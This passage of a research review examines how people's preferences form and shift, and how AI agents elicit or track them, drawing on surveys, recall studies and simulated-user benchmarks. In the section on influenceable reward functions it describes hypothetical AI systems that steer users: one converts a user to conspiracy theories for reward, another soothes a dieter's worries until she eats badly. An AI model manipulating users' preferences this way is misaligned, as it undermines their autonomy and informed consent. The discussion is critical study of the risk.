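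Spangher and colleagues attempted this for the shared judgments of groups. They collected 2.8 million texts on which people had already passed judgment, for example by accepting a paper, merging a piece of code, putting a news story on a homepage or upvoting a joke. From these they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields and divided preference into four parts:

$$P(X)=V(X)+A(X)+T(X)+\varepsilon(X)$$

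$V$ is what a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. $A$ is what a written criterion can express but a program can't check, such as whether an argument jumps to its conclusion. $T$, the articulability gap, is the shared preference that $V$ and $A$ leave out. $\varepsilon$ is noise and individual taste.

To measure the first two parts, the researchers had AI models propose criteria from examples of successful and unsuccessful texts. They turned the criteria into programs and into scoring instructions for an AI judge, then trained a model to predict people's judgments from the scores. They trained a separate full model directly on the texts and judgments. They also tried to remove misleading clues, such as the time of day a story was posted, so that the full model could not benefit from them.

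They scored each model by how often it ranked a text that people had favoured above one that they hadn't. Guessing gives 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 counts. For upvotes on stories in an online writing forum, programs scored 0.609, programs and written criteria together scored 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792. The share that could be articulated was therefore

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5}=57\%$$

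Across whole fields, written criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the predictable shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and academic peer review. The share varied more widely between individual tasks, and in some coding tasks as much as 28% was not captured. Preferences about humour were easier to put into words than the researchers had expected. For joke upvotes the share was about 85%, helped by criteria such as whether the joke misdirects the listener before the reveal.

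A gap might remain only because nobody had found the right criteria yet. Spangher and colleagues estimated how much the missing ones could add with a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to new species, many more species are probably still out there. Likewise, if a share $\mu$ of the criteria in the last round of proposals were new, and the search so far had raised the score by $G$, the estimated limit on further gains is

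$$G\cdot\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For the story upvotes, 37% of the last round's criteria were new and the search had gained 0.015, so the limit on further gains is about 0.009. That would raise the score from 0.665 to 0.674, still far below the full model's 0.792.

The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, which isn't always true. The researchers checked it by cutting their searches short at 30 points and comparing the predicted limit with the gains from later rounds. According to a footnote in the paper, the limit held at all 30, but the results in the appendix show that it clearly held at 18. Most failures came early in a search, when the estimate was based on little data. In four tasks, including predicting which papers a conference would highlight and which BBC stories people would read most, the limit was high enough that undiscovered criteria could close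 the whole gap.

The remaining gaps are evidence that written criteria can miss part of what a group values. Spangher and colleagues do not call that part tacit knowledge, because they identified it only by ruling out other explanations. AI models proposed or refined all the criteria, and an expert in the field might write better ones. An ordinary user would probably write worse ones, since few people could study thousands of accepted and rejected examples before stating their preferences.

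The figures also describe groups, so they can't be applied directly to one person. The gap tended to be wider when more people took part in a judgment, so some of it may come from how groups form opinions. One person's taste might be easier to put into words than a group's, or harder because it includes quirks that average out across a group.

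## Studies that follow people as their preferences change

Nearly all the evidence so far compares what people say with what they choose at about the same time. It can't show whether Ruth would notice that she has tired of long briefings. To find out, researchers have to question the same people at least twice, work out how their answers changed, and ask them separately whether they think they have changed. Many studies do only the first of these.

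### Ratings before and after a planned event

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to get realistic rates of preference change for the simulated users in a test of AI systems. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as how spicy they liked their food, and others concerned values, such as seeking recognition.

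At each survey, participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated them. At the next survey, they said whether it had happened and rated the six again. The surveys produced 83,024 ratings in all.

The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that rule, 17.5% of the 470 events that had happened or were under way changed preferences, and the ratings that moved shifted by an average of 3.64 points, more than half the length of the scale. An event that transformed only one preference didn't count, so a change like Ruth's would be left out.

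### How much of the movement is noise

People who rate the same thing twice often give different answers even when nothing has changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured the size of this difference in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. In two rounds, a median of 23 days apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas from 0 to 10. Each round had its own six ideas from an AI system, plus one human-written idea that appeared in both. The participants did not know in advance that an idea would be repeated.

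The scientists' two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points. The difference between two ratings includes the error from both, so its standard deviation is $1.585\times\sqrt2\approx2.24$ points. One person's rating therefore has to change by more than about 4.4 points to be distinguished from noise with 95% confidence. If Ruth scored her briefings 8 in March and 5 in April, her assistant could not be sure that her opinion of them had changed.

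The same figures give a rough idea of how much noise there might be in the *HorizonBench* ratings. Shrunk to a seven-point scale, the standard deviation is about 1.34 points. If errors follow a bell curve, a rating then has a chance $p$ of about 6% of moving by three points or more. If the six ratings vary independently, the chance that two to five of them move that far is

$$1-(1-p)^6-6p(1-p)^5-p^6\approx 5\%$$

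The table repeats the calculation for the other thresholds that Li and colleagues reported.

| Smallest change that counts | Events that qualified | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 86% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 50% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 0.1% |

Noise on this scale could produce all of the one-point and two-point movements but less than a third of the 17.5%, so the three-point threshold was sensible. The estimate may overstate the noise, because some of the scientists may really have changed their minds. It may also understate it, because a bell curve leaves out people who misread the scale or rush through a survey in a bad mood, and they can move several ratings a long way at once. About 87% of the *HorizonBench* participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may also be steadier raters than most people.

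Even when preferences really change, the event may not be the cause. Some participants' events were delayed or cancelled, and their ratings would show how much preferences change over two weeks without the event. Li and colleagues left these cases out of their estimate but released the data, so someone else could compare the two groups.

*Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) reports that people interviewed within weeks of the 2009 earthquake in Italy expressed less patience about money than people interviewed earlier that year. Their patience was still low in 2011 and 2013. Because the change appeared within weeks, lasted four years and was absent in a nearby comparison area, it is very unlikely to be noise. An agent has no comparison group for Ruth, but it can check whether a change in her preferences lasts.

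In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points, but the rise was not statistically significant, so their term "drift" is stronger than their data support. They also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and used it to pick ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but this gain disappeared when the researchers subtracted each scientist's change in score on the repeated idea. The margin of error still allows for a real gain of up to 0.45 points.

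Participants also scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. The more useful finding is that, across the group, the researchers detected no change in how much each quality counted towards the overall score. Individuals could still have shifted in opposite directions. But the result suggests that an agent should be slower to revise what it thinks a user cares about than to accept that she liked today's result less than yesterday's.

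### Whether people notice the change

Ruth's assistant could measure a change in her ratings that she hadn't noticed. The most direct test of whether people notice such changes involves a very different kind of preference, what they want in a romantic partner. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* (Driebe, Stern and colleagues, 2023) followed up participants in a 2006 speed-dating study in Berlin. About 13 years later, 204 of them again rated how important 58 characteristics were in an ideal partner, and said how they thought their ideals had changed.

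Their ideals had changed a fair amount. Across the eight groups of characteristics, such as warmth, attractiveness and status, the average correlation between people's old and new ratings was 0.42. The average correlation between the change people perceived and the change in their ratings was only 0.20. At that correlation, someone who reports an above-average shift towards wanting a wealthy partner would really have made one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

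Noisy ratings explain little of this. Earlier research found that people's ratings of an ideal partner correlated 0.85 with their own ratings three weeks later. Taking that as the reliability of the ratings, a standard formula gives the reliability of the 13-year change:

$$\frac{0.85-0.42}{1-0.42}\approx 0.74$$

People with perfect insight would therefore have shown a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.74}\approx0.86$. Answers to the question about perceived change will have been noisy too, but even if half their variation were error, the underlying correlation would be only about 0.33.

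Another possible explanation is that a person's standards changed between the two surveys, so that "very important" no longer means what it did. Health researchers call this response shift, and it would mean that the person could be right about how they changed even though their ratings suggest otherwise. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, also found poor agreement between measured and perceived change in quality of life, but it attributed much of the disagreement to faulty memory.

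People can lose track of a preference in less than thirteen years, even one as definite as their choice of medical specialty. *Factors influencing specialty choice and the effect of recall bias* compared the first-choice specialties that 174 Irish medical graduates named in their final year with those they named later as interns. Sixty named a different specialty. When asked whether their choice had changed since graduation, 36 of the 60 said yes, 22 (more than a third) said no and two couldn't remember. Of the 49 graduates who reported a change, 13 had named the same specialty both times.

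One explanation is that people infer their past views from their present ones, as the students in Goethals and Reckman's busing experiment seem to have done. According to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, people trying to remember how they felt also draw on how they now see the events, and the more their view has changed, the larger the error. This is a problem for correction boxes, because memory is least reliable for the people who have the most to correct.

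However, people's memories of how they felt do not always shift towards how they feel now. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, people who had voted for Kamala Harris remembered, a week after she lost, having been more hopeful before the election than they really were. The paper suggests that this made sense of their disappointment. People seem to want a memory that fits how they feel now, which does not always mean remembering that they felt the same way before.

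People may also remember the direction of a change better than where they started. In *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, people who worked from home recalled their past productivity as closer to its present level than it had been, but they remembered fairly reliably whether it had gone up or down. If preferences behave the same way, Ruth could answer "Do you want more background than you used to, or less?" better than "How much did you want two years ago?" However, the Berlin participants did poorly on a question about change. This may be because they were looking back over 13 years rather than a few months. People may also notice a drop in their productivity more easily than a change in their tastes.

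### Forecasting one's own tastes

A user who could foresee a change in their preferences might tell the agent in advance or ask it to check back later. Projection bias makes this difficult. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used that term in 2003 for people's tendency to expect their future tastes to resemble their current ones more than they turn out to. A familiar example is the hungry shopper who buys too much food.

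The *HorizonBench* data could test this for everyday preferences, because participants also predicted their ratings for every remaining survey. If people have projection bias, their predicted ratings should change less over the 13 weeks than their actual ratings. Random errors in the actual ratings would produce the same pattern, because participants can't predict them. To separate the two, a test would have to average over many ratings or look only at changes that persist for several surveys.

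From the third survey on, participants could also explain why a rating differed from their forecast by two points or more. About a week after the last survey, they were asked how they thought their preferences had changed. Li and colleagues used only the before-and-after ratings to set up their simulated users, and offer the rest for others to study. Those later answers could show whether people notice changes over a few months, a period much closer to Ruth's situation than 13 years. The explanations can't show this, because the survey had already pointed out the discrepancy, but they are better evidence of whether people can explain a change once they are told about it.

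Related research on personality suggests that people don't underestimate every kind of change. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026) compared laypeople's beliefs with long-term data. Laypeople underestimated change in the main personality traits in at least 90% of comparisons, but in only about 40% for leisure and social life. Expecting no change can also be correct. The adults aged 18 to 40 in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years and would stay that way for the next ten. According to the paper, those traits do develop in roughly this way.

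Preferences about briefings probably resemble leisure habits more than personality. Still, if the assistant had asked Ruth two years ago when she would stop wanting long briefings, she would have had little reason to name a date.

### Rereading an old statement

Ruth's memory matters less if the assistant can show her what she wrote. Kirk and colleagues tried this with the 530 people who returned to PRISM. They showed each person their statement from about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, asked whether it still represented their preferences, and invited them to edit it until it did.

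Meanwhile, the share of participants using AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Yet 488 of the 530 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that their old answer still represented them, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that stated preferences were fairly stable.

The edits complicate that conclusion. Given the chance, 248 people changed their text, though only 42 people had not agreed with it. At least 206 of the editors (83%) had therefore just said that the old statement still represented them. An assistant that asked only "Is this still right?" would have missed their changes.

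Many of these edits were minor. The average edit was 121 characters, about the length of a sentence, and some people only fixed their spelling or grammar. Others added an exception to a rule, limited it to certain situations, or replaced it. The researchers also used an AI model to sort the statements by topic. Only requests for personally tailored guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of people.

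The 92% might mean that people recognised their own views, or only that they agreed with a reasonable text attributed to them. Many of the statements were requests for things like honesty, accuracy and politeness, which few people would reject regardless of who wrote them. Agreeing also takes less effort than finding fault, and the choice-blindness experiments showed that people will defend a choice they never made.

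In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people could recall the exact rating they had given less than half the time. Yet when the researchers had secretly altered a rating, people gave the false one as their own in fewer than 3% of trials. Forgetting a rating is evidently not enough to make someone accept a false one. People's edits to the text also count against the idea that they were simply agreeing, since someone who wanted only to finish the survey would have left it alone.

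A control group could distinguish people who recognize their own preferences from people who agree with whatever they are shown. Researchers could show some participants another person's statement, or their own with one sentence changed to mean the opposite, and count how many still agreed. If about 90% did, the original 92% would be very weak evidence that preferences are stable.

The edits also may not record new preferences. Someone who added a sentence in 2025 may have wanted the same thing in 2023 but not thought of it, just as Bond and colleagues' participants failed to think of some of their own objectives. The people who made the edits had also just spent most of an hour talking to four AI models, which may have reminded them of something they already wanted or given them a new idea.

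### Standards that change while people judge

Developers who test AI software have met the same problem, which they call criteria drift. People revise their standards for outputs while grading them. In the 2024 experiment that gave the effect its name, nine people who build software on language models checked lists of names and organisations that a model had extracted from tweets. They gave each list a thumbs up or down, and wrote or approved criteria that a program turned into automatic checks.

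The nine participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but often discovered their criteria only by grading. Five wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they hadn't anticipated. Two at first rejected any list containing an entry that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept lists in which most entries were. One participant twice marked down an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. An agent learning from those grades would have inferred that the preference was stable, even though the participant knew it had changed.

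Each participant did this in a single session of up to 40 minutes, so their underlying tastes probably hadn't changed. They had learned what the model tended to get wrong. Plott would say they discovered their criteria, and Slovic would say they constructed them, but under either account the criteria they wrote at the start were a poor guide to the grades they gave at the end.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how seeing an AI's answers affects the criteria people write for them. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten ordinary users wrote criteria for answers such as advice on breakfast cereals or hints for an algebra problem. They wrote their first criteria after reading only the question, then added to or revised them after reading three answers.

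People wrote roughly as many criteria after seeing the AI's answers as before, but on different subjects. Beforehand, the dietitians wrote precise nutritional requirements and nothing about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they each wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about ease of understanding. Some new criteria corrected faults in the answers. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. She presumably disapproved of the diet all along but had no reason to mention it until then.

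Other new criteria described things the answers already did well. After reading an answer that opened by saying a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian asked for the verdict to come right away. Experts who had not mentioned layout began to ask for bulleted lists. Everyone had read the same three answers, and the criteria of experts and ordinary users grew more alike. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that people may have been fitting their standards to the examples. If different participants had read different answers, the researchers could have checked whether the new criteria depended on the examples or the person. Similarly, if Ruth's assistant shows her three sample briefings, all with bullet points, and she then asks for bullet points, it can't be sure whether she is fitting her standards to the samples.

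Judgments can change again after a person uses the output. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings given right after a conversation may reflect surface qualities too much and miss what the person learns only by acting on the answer. For example, a briefing may seem thorough in the morning, but by noon the reader may find that it made the one important shortage easy to miss.

An agent can also cause a change in preference that its user doesn't notice. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who wrote with an AI that suggested text as they went. They felt firmly in control throughout, but some said that they had changed their position. One described how a suggestion had turned their thoughts from an idea's benefits to its drawbacks. Another, asked directly, did not think the AI had influenced them. This evidence comes from interviews, so it can't show whether that person was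 wrong.

Experiments can at least show that using an AI influences people's preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last. If it does, a later log of their choices would correctly show that they prefer the AI, but not that using it helped produce that preference.

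## Simulated users whose preferences form during the conversation

Following real people takes months, and researchers still can't see whether someone had a preference before an AI system asked about it. Developers therefore often test agents on simulated users, which are language models instructed to play people with given preferences. This way, the developer knows what each simulated user wants. In most of these tests, the simulated user can state any preference as soon as the agent asks. But three papers from 2026 use simulated users that can't state some of their preferences until the agent shows, explains or mentions the right thing.

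### A shopper who can't yet say what she wants

In CoPref, the model by Saracay and colleagues, each simulated shopper has a target item $x^*$. Her preference on any feature $f$ is whatever value the target has, written $\phi_f(x^*)$. At turn $t$ she is aware only of the features in her preference state $S_t$, which starts nearly empty and grows with what the agent does:

$$S_{t+1}=S_t\cup\{f:\text{the agent's message raises } f \text{ in a way that suits its type}\}$$

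To enter the simulated user's state, a search feature requires only a question, an experience feature requires an example, and a credence feature requires an explanation. Once a feature enters the state, it stays there for good.

CoShop turns this model into a test, using real catalogues of clothes, films and books. Each catalogue comes with 100 simulated users based on real customers, and each user's target is a recent item that the customer bought or rated highly. Over five turns, the agent can ask the user up to 20 questions and show her up to 10 items. It then searches the catalogue alone and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the preferences she has become aware of, and the agent succeeds if she picks the target. An agent can therefore recommend the target and still fail, because the user doesn't know her own preferences well enough to recognise it.

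In one published ten-turn conversation, the user asks for a simple A-line dress, "nothing too fussy", with no hood or pockets. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asks eight questions before looking at the catalogue. From these she learns that she wants something casual, plain and black. She says she has no budget in mind and is open to any neckline. Fabric is a credence feature, so she answers that question by asking what the fabrics are like, and after reading the explanation she says she would like cotton.

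GPT-5.2 asks more questions over the next few turns, several of them about pockets again, until it has used all 20. It then shows her six black dresses, priced from $10 to $22, none with a collar. The user now knows she wants a collar, a gathered waist, no stretch and a price of $40 or less. The agent searches again and finds her target, a $34 cotton dress with puff sleeves and a frilled collar.

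Some of this is realistic, since a shopper may notice that she wants a collar when she sees six dresses without one. But she would be unlikely to discover a $40 limit by looking at dresses that cost half as much. In CoPref, the simulated user learns which value of a feature she prefers whenever an example mentions that feature. The explanation had also recommended cotton for this kind of dress. A real shopper might have asked for cotton because of that recommendation, but the simulated one asked for it because her target was cotton.

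Her first message was also misleading, because few people would describe a dress with puff sleeves and a frilled collar as "nothing too fussy". The language model playing her had only four of her preferences at that point, none of them about frills, and made up the phrase. GPT-5.2 later asked whether to rule out ruffles, a sensible question that might have kept her from getting the dress.

### How the agents did

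The table shows how often the user ended up with her target in the clothing catalogue. In the middle column, the user starts with few preferences in mind but can answer any question.

| Agent | Agent knows all preferences | User can answer any question | CoPref user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% |
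| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% |

GPT-5.2's 56% was the best result with CoPref users in any catalogue, and no agent passed 20% for books. Averaged over the three catalogues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 94.3% to 27.6%. But it averaged only 51% with users who could answer any question, so about 43 points of the drop came from having to find out the preferences at all, and about 24 from preferences it couldn't learn by asking questions alone.

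The agents brought out at most 54% of a user's preferences. They asked many questions and showed some examples, but none of them offered an explanation unless the user asked for one. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the user to confirm something she had already said. The agents also described their examples too briefly. With full catalogue descriptions instead, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%. Access to the customer's past purchases or ratings didn't help, and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower with it in all three catalogues.

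The test is strict, since a nearly identical dress counts as a failure. Saracay and colleagues also scored the chosen items from 0 to 100 by how closely they resembled the target. On this measure the five agents scored between 83 and 92 for clothes, while a random pick from a page of search results scored 68. Many shoppers who missed their target therefore still got something close to it.

The researchers also had to guess which preferences each user could state. They treated a feature as easy to state if the customer had chosen it more often than the catalogue average, and as needing an explanation if it was rare or the customer had chosen it less often. By this rule, all 100 simulated readers needed an explanation before they could have a preference about a book's author, although most real readers could name an author they like without help.

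### Twenty-five people choosing a sweater

To check CoPref against real people, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as neckline, material and price, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and answered the question again.

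Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Different people had difficulty with different features, as assumed in CoPref. This is reasonable evidence that people don't arrive with an answer to every question, even about something as familiar as a sweater.

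The result is much weaker evidence that the help produced correct answers, because the researchers counted any text in the answer box as a preference. They did not check whether a participant who typed "V-neck" would choose V-necks, or would give the same answer a week later. The study also had no comparison group that answered the same question twice with nothing in between. Many people in such a group might have typed something the second time just because they were asked again.

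### Preferences that appear when the agent mentions something

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios that mix four kinds of preference. Some are firm, but the user doesn't mention them until the agent asks. Others are flexible, and the agent loses only part of the credit for missing them. Some are impossible to satisfy, such as a colour that is out of stock, and the user accepts a substitute once she learns this. The rest are triggered, meaning that the user forms them only when the agent brings up the subject. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may want them once the agent describes a shoe that has them.

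Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, but it satisfied every preference in at most 29% of the shopping scenarios and 21% of the travel ones. The table shows its average score for each kind of preference with the standard prompt. A score of 1 means it always satisfied that kind of preference.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
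| Impossible, with a substitute | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

In shopping, triggered preferences were the hardest for every model, although the scenarios contained only about 35 of them in total. In travel, impossible preferences had the lowest score in six of the ten combinations of model and prompt, even though *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest for every model in both settings.

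The shopping scores were probably low because the agents hardly spoke to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 23 steps in the online shop and sent about two messages. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent no messages in at least half of its completed shopping runs. An agent can't trigger a preference if it buys a product without discussing any products with the user. Making the agents declare before every step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences made little difference to the stronger models.

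Some of the triggered preferences are also hard to believe. In one scenario, the user wants a tub of protein powder with exactly 19 servings, but may say so only if the agent names that size. A real person who cared that much about the size could say so when asked about it. In another, a traveller refuses to fly with three airlines but doesn't say so until the agent brings them up, which sounds more like an old dislike that she forgot to mention. Even when the agent mentioned the trigger, the simulated users failed to reveal the preference about a quarter of the time, so some of the failures weren't the agent's fault.

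### Training a model to draw preferences out

Simulated users can also help train a model. For *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to help people with writing and drawing when they don't yet know what they want. They started from finished stories, articles and drawings, had an AI list the requirements each met, and arranged these in a tree from general to specific. A simulated user who wants a poem might begin by knowing only that it should include an animal. The next levels of the tree specify a pet, then a cat.

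The simulated user can't ask for a cat until she has discovered that she wants a pet, and then that she wants a cat. She discovers a preference when the model asks about it directly or writes a draft that satisfies it. Drafts that come close can also bring her partway. After several drafts with the wrong animals, her preference for a pet may become "emerging", which means she can hint at it ("maybe a smaller animal?") but can't name it.

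The reward for each of the model's replies $r_t$ is

$$R(r_t)=\big(|I_{t+1}|-|I_t|\big)-\min\big(\lambda\max(0,\,n_t-\tau),\,1\big)$$

where $I_t$ is the set of preferences the user has discovered by turn $t$ and $n_t$ is the length of the reply. The first part gives the model one point for each new preference. The second takes away up to one point if the reply is longer than $\tau$, with $\lambda$ setting how quickly the penalty grows. For example, a reply that brings out two preferences but loses 0.4 for length earns 1.6.

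In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 out of 100 for bringing out preferences. The untrained model scored 35.2, or 39.0 when instructed to help users discover what they wanted. The trained version also wrote about a third less than the instructed one, and its final drafts met 33.7% of the user's specific requirements, compared with 30.8%. Gains varied by task, and the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't improve in technical writing.

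Untrained Qwen nearly always revised a single draft, even when the user's feedback was too vague to guide a revision. The trained version switched between offering several options and developing one of them. Models that relied on clarifying questions did badly because the simulated users couldn't answer them. That result is partly due to how Kim and colleagues built the simulation, but Ruth would also struggle to answer "What would you like changed about your briefings?"

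Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained version and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants with the trained version also tended to finish sooner, and some said it had anticipated what they were thinking. The model may have done so, or these participants may have liked a suggestion and then felt they had wanted it all along.

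CoPref and *DISCOVERLLM* both assume that a preference stays once the user has found it, and the study does support this assumption. Someone truly reversed a preference in only four of the 75 conversations. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes on average, so this result doesn't show whether preferences change over months.

### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

All three papers write out the user's preferences in advance, so the simulated users rarely have trouble putting them into words. In *ACCORD*'s checks, simulated users' answers about a preference matched their instructions 99% of the time in shopping and 91% in travel. People were much less accurate when describing their own choices between lotteries. These tests can show whether an agent helps a user notice a preference and then acts on it, but not whether it can handle a user who describes her preference badly.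 To simulate Ruth, someone would first have to write down what she wants from her briefings, which she can't do herself.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a language model could fill this gap by working out what a particular person would prefer. GPT-4o played each returning PRISM participant, using that person's demographics, statement about AI behaviour and description of their values. It then ranked the same four AI models that the participant had ranked. The researchers measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau,

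$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{6}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and 6 is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones average 0.

| Rankings compared with the participant's own | Average tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's ratings, converted to a ranking | 0.57 | 68.8% |
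| Simulated user, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user, after holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

People didn't agree perfectly with themselves, even moments apart, but the simulated users were far less accurate. The simulated users in the third row had a harder task because they judged different conversations from the ones the participant had judged. Across everyone, however, the simulated users' overall scores for the four models closely matched people's. They may therefore be good enough to decide which of two agents is better on average, but not to predict what an individual like Ruth wants.

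The simulated users also showed more position bias and sycophancy than people. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list top 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, whereas people slightly favoured the last. On a ten-point scale of sycophancy, simulated users averaged 3.4 and people 1.2. In a test of preference formation, a user who agrees with everything will seem to discover a preference for whatever the agent suggests.

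Kirk and colleagues note that they used a simple method and that better ones exist. Their result also doesn't apply directly to CoShop, where the simulated user follows a list of preferences instead of guessing a real person's. The list prevents her from simply agreeing with the agent, but it also means the agent can't persuade her of anything.

### Whether helping a user decide also steers her

An agent that helps a user form a preference may also influence which preference she forms. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why ordinary training could encourage this. Training usually assumes one fixed reward function, which scores each action by how much the person likes the result. In their version, the scores depend on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which the system's actions can change:

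$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

This is the probability that an action $a_t$ leads to a new situation $s_{t+1}$ and a new state of mind $\theta_{t+1}$.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system showed him some. The first one costs the system 100 points, because Bob dislikes it. Each later one earns 100 points, because by then he is a believer. If doing nothing scores zero, then showing him conspiracy theories at every one of $H$ steps earns

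$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

This is more than zero whenever there are more than two steps, so a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction as it goes will convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

The system could instead judge everything by Bob's original preferences, but if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep supplying them indefinitely. Under the same rule, it would keep sending Ruth long briefings because she once asked for them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each one either encouraged influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing.

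The *DISCOVERLLM* reward counts only preferences that are already in the tree, but with real users there is no tree to check against. A company might instead reward a model for the number of preferences that users state after its suggestions, but that number would rise whether the suggestions revealed preferences users already had or created new ones.

Kim and colleagues reply that their framework covers users who discover their preferences, not users who construct them, so the model can only bring out what the user is already disposed to want. They concede that a real user may begin with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what she ends up wanting. Their reply therefore holds in the simulation, but whether it holds for real users depends on whether people's preferences exist before anyone asks, which is unsettled.

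Another reply is that no agent can avoid influencing its users. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences form through interaction and that even asking about one is an intervention, so designers should govern the influence. They want changes in a person's preferences to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection, and to leave the person more in control. Ruth's assistant would influence her even if it kept quiet, because sending a long briefing every morning keeps her from finding out whether a short one would suit her better.

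Their standards are hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health until she ate badly without guilt. Alice would then approve of what it had done, even on reflection, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Requiring her to be well informed would stop the assistant from soothing her with falsehoods, but might not stop it from doing so with carefully selected true statements.

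Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, usually in ways that seem acceptable, without a theory of which preferences should count. An agent seems likely to manage this too when it is helping someone choose a dress that she can return. This is less certain for an agent that talks to the same person every day for years, since small influences could add up and she could not check her current preferences with her earlier self.

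Researchers could measure steering in real users by telling some shoppers how two fabrics feel and others how much water each one uses, then comparing what the two groups buy right away and a month later. If the groups chose differently, at least part of their preference would have come from the explanation.

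## Tests of what AI systems do with an explicit correction

If Ruth tells her assistant what has changed, the assistant still has to act on her words, in the next briefing and in later ones. Researchers test this step by giving an AI system a user's history, with or without a correction, and checking whether the output changes. The researchers decide what the user prefers, so these tests don't measure whether users know their own preferences.

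### When the user never states the change

*HorizonBench*, the test for which Li and colleagues ran their 13-week survey, covers cases where the user makes no correction. Language models wrote six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. From time to time, a life event changes some of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences, though later messages may reflect them.

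In the published example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia first likes to be encouraged with stories. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers a step-by-step plan. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant for "a confidence jolt", and the model being tested has to pick the best of five replies. One reply tells a story, one gives her three steps, and the other three each use a different style. All five suit the occasion, so the model can only choose correctly by using her current preference.

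The test has 4,245 questions of this kind, and 59% of them concern a preference that has changed. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% correct. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five other AI runs had got wrong without the history, which removed the ones with an obvious right answer.

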